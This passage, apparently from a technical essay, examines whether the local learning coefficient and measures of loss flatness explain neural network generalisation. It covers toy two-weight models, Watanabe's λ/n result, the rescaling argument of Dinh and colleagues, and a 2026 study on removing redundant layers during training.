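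The trend across several methods is good evidence that the estimates contain real information about these models, but weaker evidence for the formula. The formula predicts a relationship that is linear in bits, the logarithm of the number of levels. The paper describes the relationship as linear in bits in one place and linear in the number of levels in another, and the two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

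The LLC estimates were also only in the hundreds. With an LLC of 500 and 6.9 billion weights, the formula would allow less than a millionth of a bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unrealistic for large networks and depend on the sampler's settings. With their settings, the earlier formula for a quadratic direction implies that a direction needs a curvature of 10 to count for half its full value. Because the estimates discount gentler directions so heavily, they are closer to a measure of average sensitivity than to a count of directions. Rounding also tests sensitivity, which may be why its results agree so well with the estimates.

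The LLC estimate and the number of levels both rose during training, so anything else that changed steadily over the same steps could also produce a similar correlation. The learning rate is one candidate, because it affects how well a model tolerates quantisation. Comparing models that trained for equally long but have different LLCs would be a stronger test.

### One function, several amounts of slack

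A network can gain slack without changing its function. Suppose the output is ab²x and the target is zero, so the loss is a²b⁴. At (a, b) = (0, 1) the loss is quadratic in a and the LLC is 1/2. At (1, 0) it is quartic in b and the LLC is 1/4. The weights can move from the first point to the second through the origin, with zero loss all the way. This halves the LLC and reduces the number of bits needed to describe the weights from 10 to 5, but the network still outputs zero for every input.

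The code in the theorem avoids this ambiguity because it describes functions instead of individual weight settings. Its length depends on the most degenerate weights that compute the function, so the LLC at one checkpoint gives only an upper limit on the function's complexity. That complexity also depends on the architecture. For example, specifying the zero function takes 10 bits in a model with output cx but 5 in one with output ab²x.

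It is also unclear whether a low LLC favours a solution that people would recognise as simple. Levine explains that a small network that squares its hidden inputs can do modular addition with each active unit using a single frequency. Levine asks, as an open problem, whether every exact solution with the lowest LLC in a region has this form. The smallest interesting case is addition modulo 5 with nine hidden units. A counterexample would show that the most degenerate solution can lack this structure.

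A more direct argument links flat weights to the function they compute. The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so small changes to either affect later layers in similar ways. In *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) use this to bound the output's sensitivity to the input, assuming squared error and a perfect fit. The bound depends on the trace of the Hessian, the size of the first-layer weights and the size of the inputs.

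The bound can be very loose. In the two-weight model with target 1, the slope of the output with respect to the input is 1 at every solution. If a is the first layer, the bound on this slope is 1.4 at (1, 1) and 100 at (10, 0.1). Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown derive steadier bounds that take all the layers into account, and find that flatter networks tend to be less sensitive to their inputs. The pattern held across several architectures, including in 181 pretrained vision transformers. They argue that sharpness measures this kind of compression and is only indirectly related to generalisation. A function that responds weakly to its inputs, such as one with a constant output, can still be wrong, and a constant output usually is.

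### Slack that leaves new inputs undecided

The bits that slack saves may be the ones that would have determined what the network does on new inputs. In the earlier model with output abx + cz, where z is zero throughout training, a description of the weights can leave out c and still fit the training data. But the output depends on c when z isn't zero, so that description doesn't determine the output on those inputs.

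On inputs similar to the training data, this may rarely matter. Maddox and colleagues moved trained networks along directions of low curvature and found that their predictions hardly changed on either training or test inputs. They concluded that these directions contain no additional information about the function. This result can't be assumed to hold for unusual inputs. Belrose and Scherlis found directions that changed predictions for random noise but not for ordinary digits. The regression transformer also got worse on some unusual inputs as its LLC fell.

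Levine describes a standard example of a solution that fits training but fails elsewhere. A video game agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to move right rather than reach the coin. Both rules work equally well in training, and a test with the coin in its usual place can't distinguish them. If "move right" takes fewer bits to describe, a preference for short descriptions would favour the wrong rule. The definition of the LLC doesn't refer to the rule the designer intended.

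### The expected error of a Bayesian learner

For new data from the same source, singular learning theory gives an exact result. Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner's expected excess error after n examples is

λ/n,

plus terms that shrink faster. The excess error is how much worse the learner's predictions are, on average, than those of the true distribution. A learning coefficient of 5,000 gives an excess of 0.005 per example after a million examples, and a coefficient of 1,000 gives 0.001.

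The formula follows from the description length. A Bayesian learner that predicts the examples one at a time, updating after each one, has a total excess loss of about λ log n over n examples. The expected excess loss on the next example is the increase in this total, λ log((n + 1)/n), which is about λ/n. A quadratic direction therefore adds 1/(2n) to the error, a quartic one 1/(4n), and an exactly slack one nothing.

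The result assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the new data. The standard version also assumes that some setting of the weights represents that distribution exactly. The loss must be analytic, a strong form of smoothness, which excludes networks with ReLU units. There must also be enough examples for the smaller terms to be negligible.

The learner must also average its predictions over the whole posterior, whereas ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights. The error of the single best-fitting setting also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the multiplier isn't λ in general. A Bayesian average can benefit from a large set of good weights even if SGD never visits most of it.

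The formula applies only to solutions that already represent the true distribution, and λ determines how much error the uncertainty around them adds. A network that has memorised its training pairs doesn't represent the true rule, so some of its error remains however much the uncertainty shrinks. The formula alone therefore can't explain why a network that groks generalises better than one that memorises, even if the LLC falls during grokking.

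Experiments by Maddox and colleagues offer some support outside the Bayesian setting. They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100. As width increased, test loss fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called *double descent*. They computed effective dimensionality from training data alone, yet it followed the test loss among networks wide enough to have near-zero training loss. The widest networks had more weights but fewer effective dimensions. In a separate comparison of widths and depths, wide, shallow networks had more effective dimensions than deeper ones and did worse on new data. These results come from one family of networks on one dataset, and effective dimensionality depends on how the weights are scaled.

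### The rescaling argument

Dinh and colleagues used this dependence on scale to challenge the link between flat minima and generalisation. They proved that the layers of a ReLU network can be rescaled to raise the largest Hessian eigenvalue without limit while leaving the network's function unchanged. In the two-weight model with target 1, the eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and about 20,000 at (100, 0.01). Both settings make the same error on every new example, so a sharp minimum can generalise as well as a flat one.

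Measuring volume instead of curvature fails for a different reason. With a loss tolerance of 0.0001, the product ab can be anywhere between 0.99 and 1.01, so for a given a, b can vary over a range of width 0.02/a. The low-loss area between a = 1 and a = 2 is therefore 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014, and the area between a = 100 and a = 200 is the same. Every doubling of a adds another 0.014, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that every minimum of such a network where the layers are non-zero has an infinite low-loss region, so volume cannot be used to rank these minima.

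Several measures survive this objection, but each has another weakness.

| Measure | Effect of rescaling the layers | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue or trace | Can grow without limit | – |
| Total low-loss volume | Infinite before and after | Ranks all minima equally |
| Effective dimensionality | Changes | Depends on α |
| Exact Hessian rank | None | Misses higher-order terms |
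| Loss increase from noise proportional to each weight | None | Never moves a weight that is exactly zero |
| Exact LLC | None | Ignores steepness; unknown for most networks |
| Sampled LLC | Changes, because the sampler stays within a fixed distance | Depends on the settings |

Proportional noise works because a random change of about 1% in each weight disturbs the product ab by the same amount at (1, 1) and (100, 0.01). The exact LLC works because rescaling changes the size of a small low-loss region but not the rate at which it shrinks. Some curvature measures are also designed to remove the problem, including the one in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

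The rescaling argument refutes the claim that sharp minima must generalise badly, but it doesn't show that training often produces such unbalanced weights. In the two-weight model, weight decay and label noise both push a and b towards equal sizes. Flatness could therefore still predict generalisation among the networks that training finds.

### What happens after correcting for scale?

Flatness could plausibly help generalisation. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) compares a flat minimum to a classifier whose decision boundary has a wide margin around the training examples. If a small change in the weights moves the boundary past some examples, the boundary must have been close to them, and similar new examples might fall on the wrong side. The paper notes that rescaling can distort simple measures of sharpness, but reports that more careful measures have correlated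 well with generalisation.

Later evidence is less consistent. In their review, Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown cite a 2023 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which even sharpness measures unaffected by rescaling failed to capture the relationship with generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both sharp and flat models could generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks, and related the difference in sharpness to the geometry of the decision boundary. If the true boundary is complicated and passes close to many examples, even a correct model may have to be sensitive to changes in its weights.

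The usual intuition that flatter minima generalise better also assumes that new data shifts the loss sideways without changing its shape. A shift of 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.005 at a minimum with curvature 1, and by 0.5 at one with curvature 100. But Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown point out that there is no general reason for new data to have this effect. If the test loss differs from the training loss in some other way, the flat minimum can have the larger gap between the two.

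With cross-entropy, growing weights can also flatten the loss around well-fitted examples without improving the learned function. Networks trained with a penalty on large weights can therefore be sharper than networks trained without one and still generalise better. The success of sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat minima, doesn't establish that flatter minima generalise better, because later studies found that its benefits don't come from lower sharpness alone.

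Most of these studies measured curvature or sensitivity to disturbances, so they are stronger evidence against sharpness as a general predictor than against the LLC. The LLC hasn't had an equally broad test. Such a test would compare many networks with the same architecture, data and training loss to see whether those with a lower LLC have lower error on new examples.

### Removing redundant layers

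Some redundancy is easy to use in practice. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, removed the last layers of image classifiers partway through training. After each pass through the data, they measured the ratio of the spread of each layer's activations within classes to the spread between classes. They labelled a layer as still building a representation if this ratio had risen since the first pass, and as mostly compressing one if it had fallen. Once these labels had stayed the same for 15 passes, they replaced the compressing layers with a simple classifier and continued training.

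The method removed between 35.2% and 94.2% of the weights, after 7.9% to 52% of the planned training. Across 21 combinations of network and dataset, the resulting networks had an average accuracy rank of 1.86 (lower is better), compared with 2.86 for full training. The difference wasn't statistically significant, which suggests they did about as well as fully trained networks. A standard method that prunes individual parts of the network early in training was also competitive when it removed 30% of the weights, but not when it removed 70%.

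These networks had far more weights than they needed, but the removed weights weren't necessarily slack, because taking out the last layers changes the output completely until the new classifier has learned to replace them. Sciandra and colleagues also trained shortened networks from scratch, and many did well too, as long as the cut wasn't too early in the network. Much of the redundancy therefore came from the choice of architecture and didn't have to develop during training.

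The two-weight model shows why the number of removable weights and the amount of slack can differ. Replacing abx with cx removes half the weights without changing what the model can compute, and the LLC at a target of 1 is 1/2 both before and after. But setting either a or b to zero without retraining makes the output zero for every input, even though the model has a slack direction along the hyperbola.
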